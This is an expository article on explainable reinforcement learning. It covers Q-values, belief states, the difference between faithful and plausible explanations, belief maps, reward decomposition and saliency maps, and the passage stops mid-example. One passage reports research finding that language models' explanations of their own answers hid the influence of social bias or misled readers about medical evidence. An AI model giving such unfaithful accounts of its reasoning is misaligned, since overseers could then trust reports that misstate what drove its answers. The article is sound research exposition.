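# Explaining What Learned Agents Believe, Why They Act and Which Values They Serve

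## What there is to explain in a learned agent

Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. An agent is a program that observes a situation and acts, which changes the situation it faces next. Examples include a chess program, the controller of a robot arm, and a language model operating a computer. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to earn higher scores in future, without being shown the right move. Today's strong agents are mostly neural networks, and what they have learned is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreement on how to classify the methods. The most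 important question about any method is whether its explanations describe what produced the action or are merely plausible.

### A robot with two battery levels

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its decisions depend only on its battery charge, and the two possible levels, high and low, are the *states*. The *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or (on low charge only) to go home and recharge. Each can earns a *reward* of 1. If the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The rule that assigns these rewards is the *reward function*. A designer wrote this one by hand, but other systems learn theirs from people.

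A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a complete policy for this robot. To tell a good policy from a bad one, the agent can estimate a *Q-value*: the total future reward it will get by taking a given action in a given state. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition, written out here term by term:

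$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\operatorname{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots\;\big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\,\big]$$

The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is the sum of the discounted rewards *r* that follow if the agent then keeps to the policy π, averaged over chance outcomes. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how long it takes to arrive. At γ = 0.9, a can found ten steps from now counts for about a third of a can found now. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) interprets the discounted sum as the total reward the agent would expect if the run had probability 1 − γ of ending after each step.

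The textbook leaves the robot's odds as letters. Suppose a search finds two cans on average and a wait finds one; a search on high charge leaves the battery low half the time; and a search on low charge kills the battery half the time. These are then the figures for a robot on low charge that acts as well as possible afterwards:

| Action on low charge | Expected reward this step | Q-value at γ = 0.9 | Q-value at γ = 0.5 |
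|---|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.5 | 11.29 | 0.83 |
| Wait | 1 | 12.17 | 2.00 |
| Recharge | 0 | 12.41 | 1.67 |

The robot's best action is to wait when γ = 0.5 but to recharge when γ = 0.9, even though recharging is the only action that can never find a can.

This agent needs to learn only five numbers, three for low charge and two for high. After every step, it can nudge its estimate for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Anyone can read the resulting table. But when the states are camera images, there are far too many for a table, so a neural network computes the Q-values instead. Some networks output the action directly, without computing Q-values.

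### Four questions about one action

If the office staff find the robot in a corridor with a flat battery and ask why, they could be asking about any of four things. The first is what the robot believed, since perhaps a faulty gauge read "high". The second is what it expected to happen, since an agent that rarely ran flat in training may greatly underestimate the risk of a search. The third is how it picked the action. Many agents take the action with the largest Q-value, but some choose at random part of the time, and the robot may have done so here. The fourth is what goal it was pursuing, since the designer may have forgotten the penalty for a rescue. The robot would look the same in every case, but each would need a different repair: a new gauge, more training, another selection rule or a corrected reward function.

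The question of what the agent works for has two layers, the reward function and human values. A reward function is a set of numbers. *Human values* are what people care about. Here, they might include not having to carry a robot upstairs, and the −3 is someone's attempt to express that as a number. A *value-aligned agent* is one whose behaviour serves the values of the people it acts for. A high Q-value is not evidence of alignment, because it only estimates reward.

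A learned agent can act badly even when its belief about the situation is correct. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a language model navigate a small grid drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They separate the model's belief about the current state, its preferences over outcomes, and the mechanism that turns the two into an action. A fault in any of these can produce the same bad move. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens, and the researchers obtained the reports by querying the model separately from the run in which it acted. Still, it would probably be wrong to explain those moves by saying that the agent had not noticed the wall.

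### Two senses of belief

The can-collecting robot reads its state from a gauge, but most agents have only partial evidence of theirs. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. For such cases, the field defines belief precisely as a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything the agent has observed and done.

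Their worked example is a row of four cells. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a robot that hits the end of the row stays put. At the start the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three blank cells, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It moves east and does not see the goal. Had it started in cell 2, it would very probably be standing on the goal now, so most of that possibility drops out. Rescaling what is left gives (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After another move east, still without the goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The robot has seen nothing except blank corridor, and it now has good grounds to think it is at the far right. The general rule for the update is

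$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

where *b* is the old belief, *T* the chance that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and *O* the chance of then observing *o*. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. An agent that keeps this distribution can forget the rest of its history, because nothing else in the history would help it earn more.

A neural network contains no such labelled list, and researchers use the word "belief" more loosely, to varying degrees. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), a belief is a part of the network's internal state that carries a lot of information about past observations, while a desire carries information about the agent's actions and is independent of those observations. Herrmann and Levinstein set stricter standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They say a belief-like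 representation should be accurate, coherent across related statements, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) showed in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* that the formal and looser senses of belief are connected. They trained networks with a running memory to estimate Q-values in mazes and on a simulated mountain hike, computed or approximated the correct belief separately, and measured how much information the memory shared with it. Although nobody had told the networks to track a probability distribution, the shared information rose during training for facts that mattered to good control and fell for facts that did not. So an agent's *learned belief*, meaning whatever its training has led it to represent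 about the present or expect of the future, is likely to have gaps where tracking the facts did not help it earn reward. Shared information also does not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, since a network can encode a fact without acting on it.

### Reasons that lie ahead

When an image classifier labels a photograph "cat", an explanation can point to the ears and whiskers, and the classifier had correct labels to learn from. An agent has no correct action to copy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that feedback may arrive long after the decision that mattered.

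The battery table shows the difficulty. Two robots, one with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.5, are both low on charge and receive exactly the same input, but one goes home and the other waits. The explanation "the battery was low" would be identical for both, so it cannot be the whole reason for either. The rest of the reason depends on the cans the robot has yet to find on future trips and on what it will do on those trips. Similarly, in an example from Qing and colleagues, a navigation system may send a driver down an odd side street because of a traffic jam that the driver never sees.

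An agent sometimes acts only to gain information. A lost robot may stop to read a sign, although this earns no reward and brings it no closer to its goal. In Kaelbling and colleagues' framework, this is an ordinary action, chosen because the robot can make better choices later if it is less uncertain about its location. An explanation of the action has to include what the robot believed beforehand, how it expected the sign to change that belief, and which later decisions depend on the change.

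### Faithful, plausible, or just a good match

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the vocabulary that most later work uses. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the output, which for an agent is an action. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. When the explanation is itself a simplified model that can make choices, *fidelity* is how often that model chooses the same action as the policy it imitates.

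An explanation can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose the can-collecting robot has a clock and was trained in an office where its battery always runs low at about four in the afternoon. Engineers have analyzed its network and know that it ignores the battery gauge and sends the robot home at four. The robot then moves to a new office, where its battery can run low at any hour.

- "It goes home because its battery is low." Everyone believes this. It is false, and as a rule it disagrees with the robot every time the battery runs down at noon. It is plausible and nothing more.
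- "It goes home when the corridor lights are on." The lights are on a timer set to four, so the rule picks the right action every time and has perfect fidelity. But the robot has no light sensor, and the staff find the idea silly.
- "The clock reading raises the Q-value of recharging." This is faithful. The staff don't believe it, and since it names no hour it cannot choose an action, so it has no fidelity to measure.

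A simplified model's fidelity also depends on the situations in which it is tested. If the timer is moved to five, the corridor-lights rule starts to fail. A mismatch in choices is good evidence that a model has the process wrong, but a model can still have it wrong when every choice matches.

Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. Agreement with the correct answer is also a poor guide to faithfulness. In *Why2Speak* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of cases in which a model's stated type of intervention matched the correct one from 0.378 to as much as 0.474. The model had become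 better at naming the correct category, but the paper warns against taking this as evidence that it reported its own reasons more faithfully.

Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is out of reach, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and they argue for measuring faithfulness by degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring it an open validation problem, since nobody can observe the decision process directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) separates behavioural faithfulness, which an observer can assess from the agent's written reasoning and actions alone, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires intervening on the steps in between. Terminology is also inconsistent.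 *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) uses "fidelity" for how far performance drops when researchers remove whatever the explanation marked as critical.

### Explained afterwards or readable from the start

A *post-hoc explanation* comes after training and does not change the agent. One common kind is a *surrogate model*, a simple, readable model trained to imitate a complex policy. The alternative is to build an agent whose policy people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024) reserve the word "interpretability" for this built-in property and argue that high-stakes uses such as driving and medicine need it so that people can inspect a policy before deployment. Among the papers that produce a readable policy, Saulières counts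 54 that learn it directly and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque policy.

A readable agent has an advantage over a surrogate on faithfulness, because the rules people read are the ones that choose its actions, while a surrogate can at best closely match the agent it explains. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be checked. For example, researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language network focuses on each part of its input, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

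Methods also differ in how much they try to explain. Some explain a single decision, such as why a robot went home just now, while others describe the whole policy, or what the robot generally does. *STACHE* (2025) explains single decisions. It treats the policy as a black box and searches for the range of nearby situations in which the action stays the same, and for the smallest change to the situation that would alter the action. The search is exact for the policies it covers, so its account of the agent's behaviour is reliable, but it does not show the computation behind that behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) observes that whole-policy summaries which group situations into clusters often rest on a limited sample of behaviour, and typically lack any formal check on how closely they reflect the real decision process or whether they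 hold in situations the agent has not met.

### What overseers want from an explanation

People responsible for an agent meant to serve human values have several uses for explanations. They want to find faults. *STACHE* opens with the example of a taxi agent that generally drives well and then turns into a wall. The agent's total reward helps little with finding such faults, as *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) points out, whereas knowing the specific way a policy fails can guide retraining. They also want to predict what the agent will do next, and some studies test explanations by asking people to make such predictions.

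The objective itself may also be wrong. If we remove the −3 for a rescue from the can-collecting robot's reward function and keep γ at 0.9, searching becomes its best action on a low battery, with a Q-value of 14.50 against 13.95 for recharging. The robot will repeatedly run out of power while earning an excellent score, and only someone who asks what objective it is pursuing will see that the fault is in the reward function.

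Finally, overseers need to avoid trusting the agent more than it deserves, and a bad explanation can leave them worse off than none. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) reports cases in which language models' explanations of their own answers hid the influence of social bias, and cases in which their explanations of answers to medical questions misled readers about which evidence had affected the answer. A reviewer who checked only whether the explanations sounded sensible could have accepted both kinds.

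## Splitting a value estimate into expected events and rewards

A Q-value adds up the rewards an agent expects after an action, so it doesn't show how large each reward is or when it will arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, so the drone goes down. These two similar numbers don't show that the route down gives a small reward at almost every step, while the route up gives none until the end.

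Researchers recover the detail by splitting the Q-value according to which states the agent expects to visit, which kinds of reward it expects to collect, or when it expects to collect them. These splits suit agents that choose the action with the largest Q-value. Many other agents use a value estimate only during training, to improve a separate policy network that picks the actions. Splitting that estimate shows what shaped the policy, but not what the policy computed when it acted.

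### Where the agent expects to go

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, train a second table alongside the Q-values. For each state and action, this *belief map*, written H, holds the number of times the agent expects to take every possible action in every possible state from then on. Later visits count for less, by the same discount that applies to rewards. For the can-collecting robot on low charge, with γ = 0.9 and the odds used earlier, the finished map is:

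| Next action | Searches on high charge | Recharges | Waits on low charge | Searches on low charge | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 6.21 | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 12.41 |
| Wait | 5.59 | 3.41 | 1 | 0 | 12.17 |
| Search | 5.90 | 3.10 | 0 | 1 | 11.29 |
| *Average reward each time* | *2* | *0* | *1* | *−0.5* | |

Apart from rounding, each Q-value is the sum of the counts in its row, each multiplied by the reward at the bottom of its column. The map shows why going home now is better than waiting, even though going home never finds a can. It brings the robot 0.62 more (discounted) searches on high charge, which are worth 1.24, more than the single can it would get by waiting.

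The counts themselves are an old idea. Peter Dayan introduced the "successor representation", a table of expected future visits, in 1993 to help agents learn, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) still computes Q-values from visits and rewards in this way. Yau and colleagues wanted the counts as an explanation, so they needed them to match the Q-values the agent had actually learned, mistakes included. They got this by copying the learning rule. After each step, standard Q-learning adjusts one entry of the Q-table, and their method adjusts the matching entry of H:

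$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma\,Q(s',a^{*})-Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\big[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma\,H(s',a^{*})-H(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here *s′* is the state the agent has just reached, *a\** is the action with the highest Q-value there, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The symbol **1** with subscript *s,a* is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The belief map's update uses this record of a visit in place of the reward in the Q-table's update.

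A belief map is *consistent* if multiplying it by the rewards always gives back the Q-value:

$$\sum_{x,u} H(s,a)[x,u]\;R(x,u)=Q(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Yau and colleagues prove by induction that this equation holds throughout training, provided that both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. Both sides are zero at the start. If the equation holds before an update, multiplying every term of the rule for H by the rewards turns the old map into the old Q-value, the 1 into the reward *r*, and the next state's map into the next state's Q-value. This gives the rule for Q, so the equation still holds after the update.

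Consistency alone does not show that a map is right. Recharging earns no reward, so the "Recharges" column could contain any numbers and the map would still give the correct Q-values. The reason to trust the map is that it received the same updates as the Q-table, on the same experience.

The blackjack experiment shows how this can help an overseer. Yau and colleagues trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed store of past play. For a hand totalling 7 against a dealer's 5, the poorly trained agent's map gave too much weight to going bust after taking a card, so the agent sticks early. (No single card can take a hand of 7 past 21, so the expected busts must come from later cards.) Someone who only watched it play might blame a reward function that punishes losing too heavily, but an overseer who sees the map has reason to suspect the training data instead.

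### What the impossibility proof rules out

According to the paper's abstract, general post-hoc methods for explanations of this kind are impossible, and the information "must be collected in conjunction with training the agent." The proof uses a small example in which an agent starts at a fork and can go to an upper or a lower room. In each room, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other gives a reward of 1, with no discounting. A fully trained agent gives both first moves a Q-value of 2. One such agent may break the tie by going up and another by going down, but the value of the starting position is 2 for both, so nobody can tell from that value which future either agent expects.

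A tie like this occurred in a taxi game, where the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The belief maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different routes that were equally good. The difficulty also arises without ties. A Q-value is one number, but a belief map has an entry for every state and action, so a great many maps fit any single value.

Still, the theorem is narrower than the abstract's claim. It concerns problems with more than one optimal policy, and it assumes that the explainer can see only the values. It does not rule out getting an explanation from the network's internals, because a network may compute much about the future that it does not output. Yau and colleagues say that they do not study the agent's internal computations.

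It also doesn't rule out simulating the policy, which the paper does for comparison. But a simulation shows what will happen when the agent acts, which can differ from what its training led it to expect. Simulating the timid blackjack agent's hands with a fair deck shows the real frequency of busts, but not the mistaken expectation that explains its play. The simulation and the belief map also differed when an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Simulating from one starting point gave the same run every time, while the belief map spread over many states, probably because the agent saw only a coarse version of its position and speed.

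Another option is to train a separate predictor on fresh experience once the policy is finished. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) does this successfully for the probabilities of future events. Like a simulation, though, the predictor learns what really follows an action, which may differ from the future the Q-values were built from. An engineer with a complete training log could rebuild the belief map itself by replaying the log and running both update rules again. So post-hoc methods work for finding out what the agent will do next, but the claim holds for someone who has only the Q-values and wants to know which expected future they were built from.

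The consistency guarantee fails for deep networks. A network starts with random weights, so the two sides of the equation do not match at the outset and the induction has no base case. A second network then has to learn H, and it makes its own errors. Yau and colleagues found that maps from deep agents were similar to those from tabular agents, though the contrasts between actions were noticeably fuzzier. They warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and, in extreme cases, to hold the wrong party accountable for an accident.

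Size is another obstacle. Even the pole-balancing task, reduced to 162 states and two actions, needs 324 entries for each action in each state. Towers and colleagues observe that nobody has shown a split by state to work in complex environments. Yau and colleagues suggest, as future work, recording human concepts instead of raw states, so that a chess agent's move could be explained by its expectation of pinning a knight later.

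### Which kinds of reward tipped the balance

Designers often build a reward function by adding several parts together, such as points for speed and penalties for collisions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) give the agent those parts separately. For each action, the agent learns one Q-value per type of reward, and it chooses the action with the largest total. To explain why the agent preferred one action to another, they subtract one action's Q-values from the other's, type by type. They call the result a *reward difference explanation* and draw it as a bar chart.

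Suppose a delivery robot takes route A instead of route B, and A's scores differ from B's by +6 for speed, +2 for comfort, −1 for battery and −4 for safety. Route A wins by 3 points overall. Four differences are easy to read, but some reward functions have more than ten reward types. For those, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which consists of two short lists.

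The list of advantages is the smallest set that outweighs all the disadvantages put together. The disadvantages come to 1 + 4 = 5, and speed alone is worth 6, so the list is just {speed}. The list of disadvantages is there to show why every item on the first list was needed. To find it, we drop the smallest advantage from the first list, add up what is left, and look for the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds this sum. Dropping speed leaves 0. Either battery or safety would exceed that, and the rule prefers the larger, so the second list is {safety}. The robot's explanation is that it took route A because it was faster, although it was less safe. In symbols, with Δ<sub>c</sub> as the difference for reward type *c* and *d* as the total disadvantage:

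$$\mathrm{MSX}^{+}=\text{smallest } M \text{ with } \sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

$$\mathrm{MSX}^{-}=\text{smallest } M \text{ with } \sum_{c\in M}(-\Delta_c)>\sum_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c$$

The lists can change abruptly. If the advantage in speed were 4 instead of 6, route A would still win, by 1 point, but speed alone would no longer outweigh the 5 points of disadvantage. The explanation would have to include comfort too, and it would need both battery and safety to show that speed and comfort were both necessary. It would then contain all four reasons, so it would be no shorter than the full list.

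The bars also depend on the weights the designer chose for the reward function. If the designer had doubled the safety penalty and the robot still behaved the same way, the safety bar would be −8 and route B would have the higher value by 1. A safety bar of −4 does not mean that people would accept the risk.

The bars are parts of the total that the agent compares when it chooses, so they are more likely to be a faithful explanation than one composed afterwards. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find reward decomposition appealing because it avoids some concerns about other methods. But a part can be wrong about the future even when the total determines the choice, and Juozapaitis and colleagues show that whether it is wrong depends on how the agent learns the parts.

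One earlier algorithm, HRA, trains each part of the value estimate as though the agent were going to act for that reward alone. In a small grid with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs, an HRA agent reached the cell next to the best treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. Its decomposed values explain why. HRA estimated the gold part as if the agent would later collect the gold, and the treasure part as if it would still take the treasure. Walking into the wall kept both rewards in the estimate, while taking the treasure would have ended the game before the agent could collect the gold.

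Another algorithm, a version of the SARSA learning rule, estimates the value of the policy the agent follows while exploring. During training the agent sometimes acts at random, and the effects of the resulting mistakes stay in the estimates after it stops exploring. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid both problems by finding the action that is best overall, then updating every part on the assumption that the agent will take it. They prove that, for table-based agents, each part then converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. As with belief maps, the proof doesn't extend to deep networks. In the grid, where they could calculate the correct values, a neural version of their method came very close to them, while HRA's parts were far off.

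The charts also showed that an agent controlling a simulated lunar lander generally chose its actions for "shaping" rewards, which are hints about speed, angle and distance that the task's designers add to make learning easier. The designers also reward safe landings and penalize crashes, but the crash penalty hardly mattered, even when the agent fired its main engine near the pad, where one would expect avoiding a crash to be the main reason. The shaping rewards for speed and distance explained that choice. The agent's behaviour didn't reveal this, because it landed safely and consistently. A developer would want to know, since an agent that follows the hints may go wrong wherever they differ from the real goal.

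This method needs a reward function that can be split into meaningful components, and the components must be available during training. When the reward function is a single block of code, *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code so that it returns each component separately, and to give each one a short name. This saves work, but a misleading name would produce a plausible but wrong explanation, so somebody should check the names against the code.

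### Do reward bars help people?

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University who were not studying computer science and had not taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of the four objects around it, some friendly and some hostile. The agent had learned separate Q-values for six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one.

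Participants went through the same 14 decisions in sessions of about two hours. At each decision they first predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. One group saw reward bars for every possible action. Another saw saliency maps, which are heat maps showing which parts of the input most affected the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, everyone described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against four basic facts about the agent, including that it tries to maximize its score.

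People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005), but neither kind alone produced a significant improvement. The researchers then pooled the groups and compared those of the 124 people who had seen reward bars with those who had not. The bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

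The reward bars helped some participants find a flaw in the agent's Q-values. The agent almost never attacked a friendly fort, but its Q-values included heavy expected penalties for doing so, even for actions that attacked enemies. The researchers called this "paranoia" and traced it to SARSA. The agent had hit friendly forts at random while exploring, and its estimates still included those accidents. Only eight participants noticed. All eight had seen the reward bars, but they were a small share of the participants who had. The bars looked wrong but were a faithful explanation, because they accurately showed the agent's mistaken expectation.

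However, participants with reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who had only saliency maps (p = 0.007). *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, the shorter conference version by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), reports 17 cases of people running out of time in the group that saw both, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

People who described the agent better did not predict its actions better. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved during the session. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. At another, everyone who had only reward bars was wrong. The bars did seem to help in the three situations that involved an enemy tank. Most people expected the agent to attack the tank before it could damage a friendly city, but the agent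 ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. None of its six reward types concerned tanks, and people who had seen the bars were more likely to realize that it preferred to attack forts.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence about reward bars. The group that saw both explanations could also see up to four times as many rows of saliency maps as the maps-only group, which may explain part of its advantage. The game had only four possible actions, which already put 24 bars on the screen, and Anderson and colleagues say they do not know whether the results would carry over to a game with hundreds of options.

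### When each reward should arrive

Reward bars would separate the drone's coins from its treasure, but they would not show that the treasure comes last. Towers and colleagues deal with this through *temporal reward decomposition*. Their network outputs a list for each action instead of a single number. The list gives the discounted reward the agent expects at each of the next *N* steps, followed by one figure for everything after that. For the drone, the lists are:

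- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

Adding up a list gives the ordinary Q-value, and the agent picks its action by comparing these sums. The reverse is impossible, since countless lists add up to 3.52. This also affects training. When the researchers trained only the sum to be correct, the network did not learn the right list. They had to train each entry separately, towards a target made from the list for the next state:

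$$\big(\,r,\;\gamma v'_0,\;\gamma v'_1,\;\dots,\;\gamma v'_{N-2},\;\gamma(v'_{N-1}+v'_N)\,\big)$$

The reward the agent has just received goes first in the list. The entries *v′* are the rewards the agent expects from the next state if it takes the best action there. Each moves one place later, because a reward two steps away from the next state is three steps away from this one. The last two entries merge to keep the list the same length.

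Towers and colleagues tried this on agents that already knew how to play Atari video games. For each agent, they trained a new network to learn from the old agent's recorded play and imitate its choices, then continue practising by itself. In Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, the new agents scored about as well as the old ones or slightly better, and training ran about 10% slower. The lists explain the new agent, not the one it imitates. There is good reason to think they are faithful to the new agent, because it computes its choice from them.

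In Space Invaders, the list showed rewards arriving every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the agent can shoot. These agents count most rewards as 1 or 0, so an expected reward of 0.9 can be read as 90% confidence. The agent was highly confident of hits 6 and 15 steps ahead, but its predictions for the third and fourth hits were spread over several steps. Expected rewards can't be read as confidence when rewards are larger or more varied, because an expected 2 points could mean a certain 2 points or an even chance of 4 points or nothing.

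Comparing the lists for two actions shows how the choice changes the rewards the agent expects. In the submarine game Seaquest, the lists for firing now and doing nothing differed by one spike up and one spike down, then agreed. The agent expected the same reward either way, but a little later if it held its fire. In Breakout, the researchers combined the lists with saliency maps and found that the ball mattered most for the next reward, while the remaining bricks mattered more for a reward 40 steps away.

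A list of rewards still doesn't show what will earn them. For games that last hundreds or thousands of steps, the network must either produce very long lists or combine several steps into each entry, which makes the timing less precise.

The method of Ruggeri and colleagues estimates the probability of each event at each future step. If every event has a fixed reward, multiplying these probabilities by the rewards gives the expected rewards at each step. The predictor learns the discounted total number of times an event will happen within one step, within two steps, and so on. Subtracting each total from the next and removing the discount gives the probability of the event at the later step. The predictor trains on exploratory behaviour, so its data also include the results of actions the finished policy would never take.

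They tested the predictor on a taxi game with a limited fuel tank and random traffic that wastes fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the predictor showed the taxi picking up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and dropping them off after about 10. With 9 units, it showed a detour to refuel and a pickup no earlier than step 18. The policy had learned a threshold between 9 and 10 units, which a single Q-value would not have shown. The charts also showed some chance of refuelling even with 10 units, because the taxi turns back if it meets traffic early.

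The game is small enough to calculate the true probabilities, and the average errors were typically about two percentage points or less. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable, but the largest errors give some reason for caution. They reached about 28 percentage points for actions the policy chose and about 78 for actions it rejected. The second figure is relevant to questions such as why the taxi did not turn east, which are about rejected actions.

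## Tracing an action to the inputs and causes behind it

A Q-value split into events, rewards or times shows what future an agent expects from an action, but not what in its present situation led it to choose that action. When the can-collecting robot goes home, its owner may want to know whether the battery gauge, the clock or something in the camera image caused it to. Researchers usually investigate this by changing something, such as pixels, facts about the situation or the agent's own actions, and seeing what else changes. Their choice of what to change limits what they can explain.

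### Heat maps of the screen

One way to make a saliency map, the kind of heat map that Anderson and colleagues tested, is to use calculus to find how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Maps made this way are often hard to read, because the slight changes can add up to an image unlike anything in the game. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blur part of the image instead. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain, whereas covering it with a grey square would put a new object on the screen.

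They blur one small patch of the latest frame at a time, run the agent on the result, and score the patch by how far the output moves:

$$S_{\pi}(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\rVert^2$$

Here *I* is the sequence of frames up to time *t*, *I′* is the same sequence with the latest frame blurred around the point (*i*, *j*), and π<sub>u</sub> is the list of numbers, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. Bright spots on the resulting map mark the parts of the frame that affect what the agent does. These agents also estimate the value of the situation, which is how much reward they expect, and the same method gives a second map of the parts that affect that estimate.

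One Pong agent won over 95% of the time, often with a shot its opponent could not return. The maps showed that while the agent lined up this shot, its output depended on little except the position of its own paddle, and hardly at all on the ball. The researchers concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that works because this opponent is completely predictable. Before seeing the maps, they had watched it play and thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high.

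Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained some agents with "hint" pixels on the screen that indicated an expert agent's most likely move, and others with random hint pixels. The two kinds of agent looked alike when they played, but their saliency maps were clearly different. The researchers then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. After watching ordinary videos, 35.5% chose the agent that did not rely on hints, and after watching videos with saliency maps, 58.1% did. Everyone saw the videos in that order, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the agents a second time.

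Saliency maps can also help researchers find a fault in the reward function. Several weak Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts. This prompted the researchers to look at the rewards, and they noticed that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it, so it had no direct penalty to learn from.

### Which inputs matter to this particular action?

The blur score combines the changes in all the actions, so it also picks up anything that makes the whole situation better or worse. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from chess, in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has nothing to do with the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so earlier methods highlight it.

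Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), removes one piece at a time and measures two things. The first is whether the loss hurts the chosen move *â* in particular. SARFA converts the Q-values into shares that add up to one, and finds how much the chosen move's share falls:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

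The second is whether the loss rearranges the other moves. SARFA leaves out the chosen move, works out the shares of the rest before and after, and measures the difference between the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when they are identical. It then combines the two results so that the score is low if either is low:

$$K=\frac{1}{1+D},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

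Suppose three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and −3, so the program plays the first. Removing each of three pieces might have these effects:

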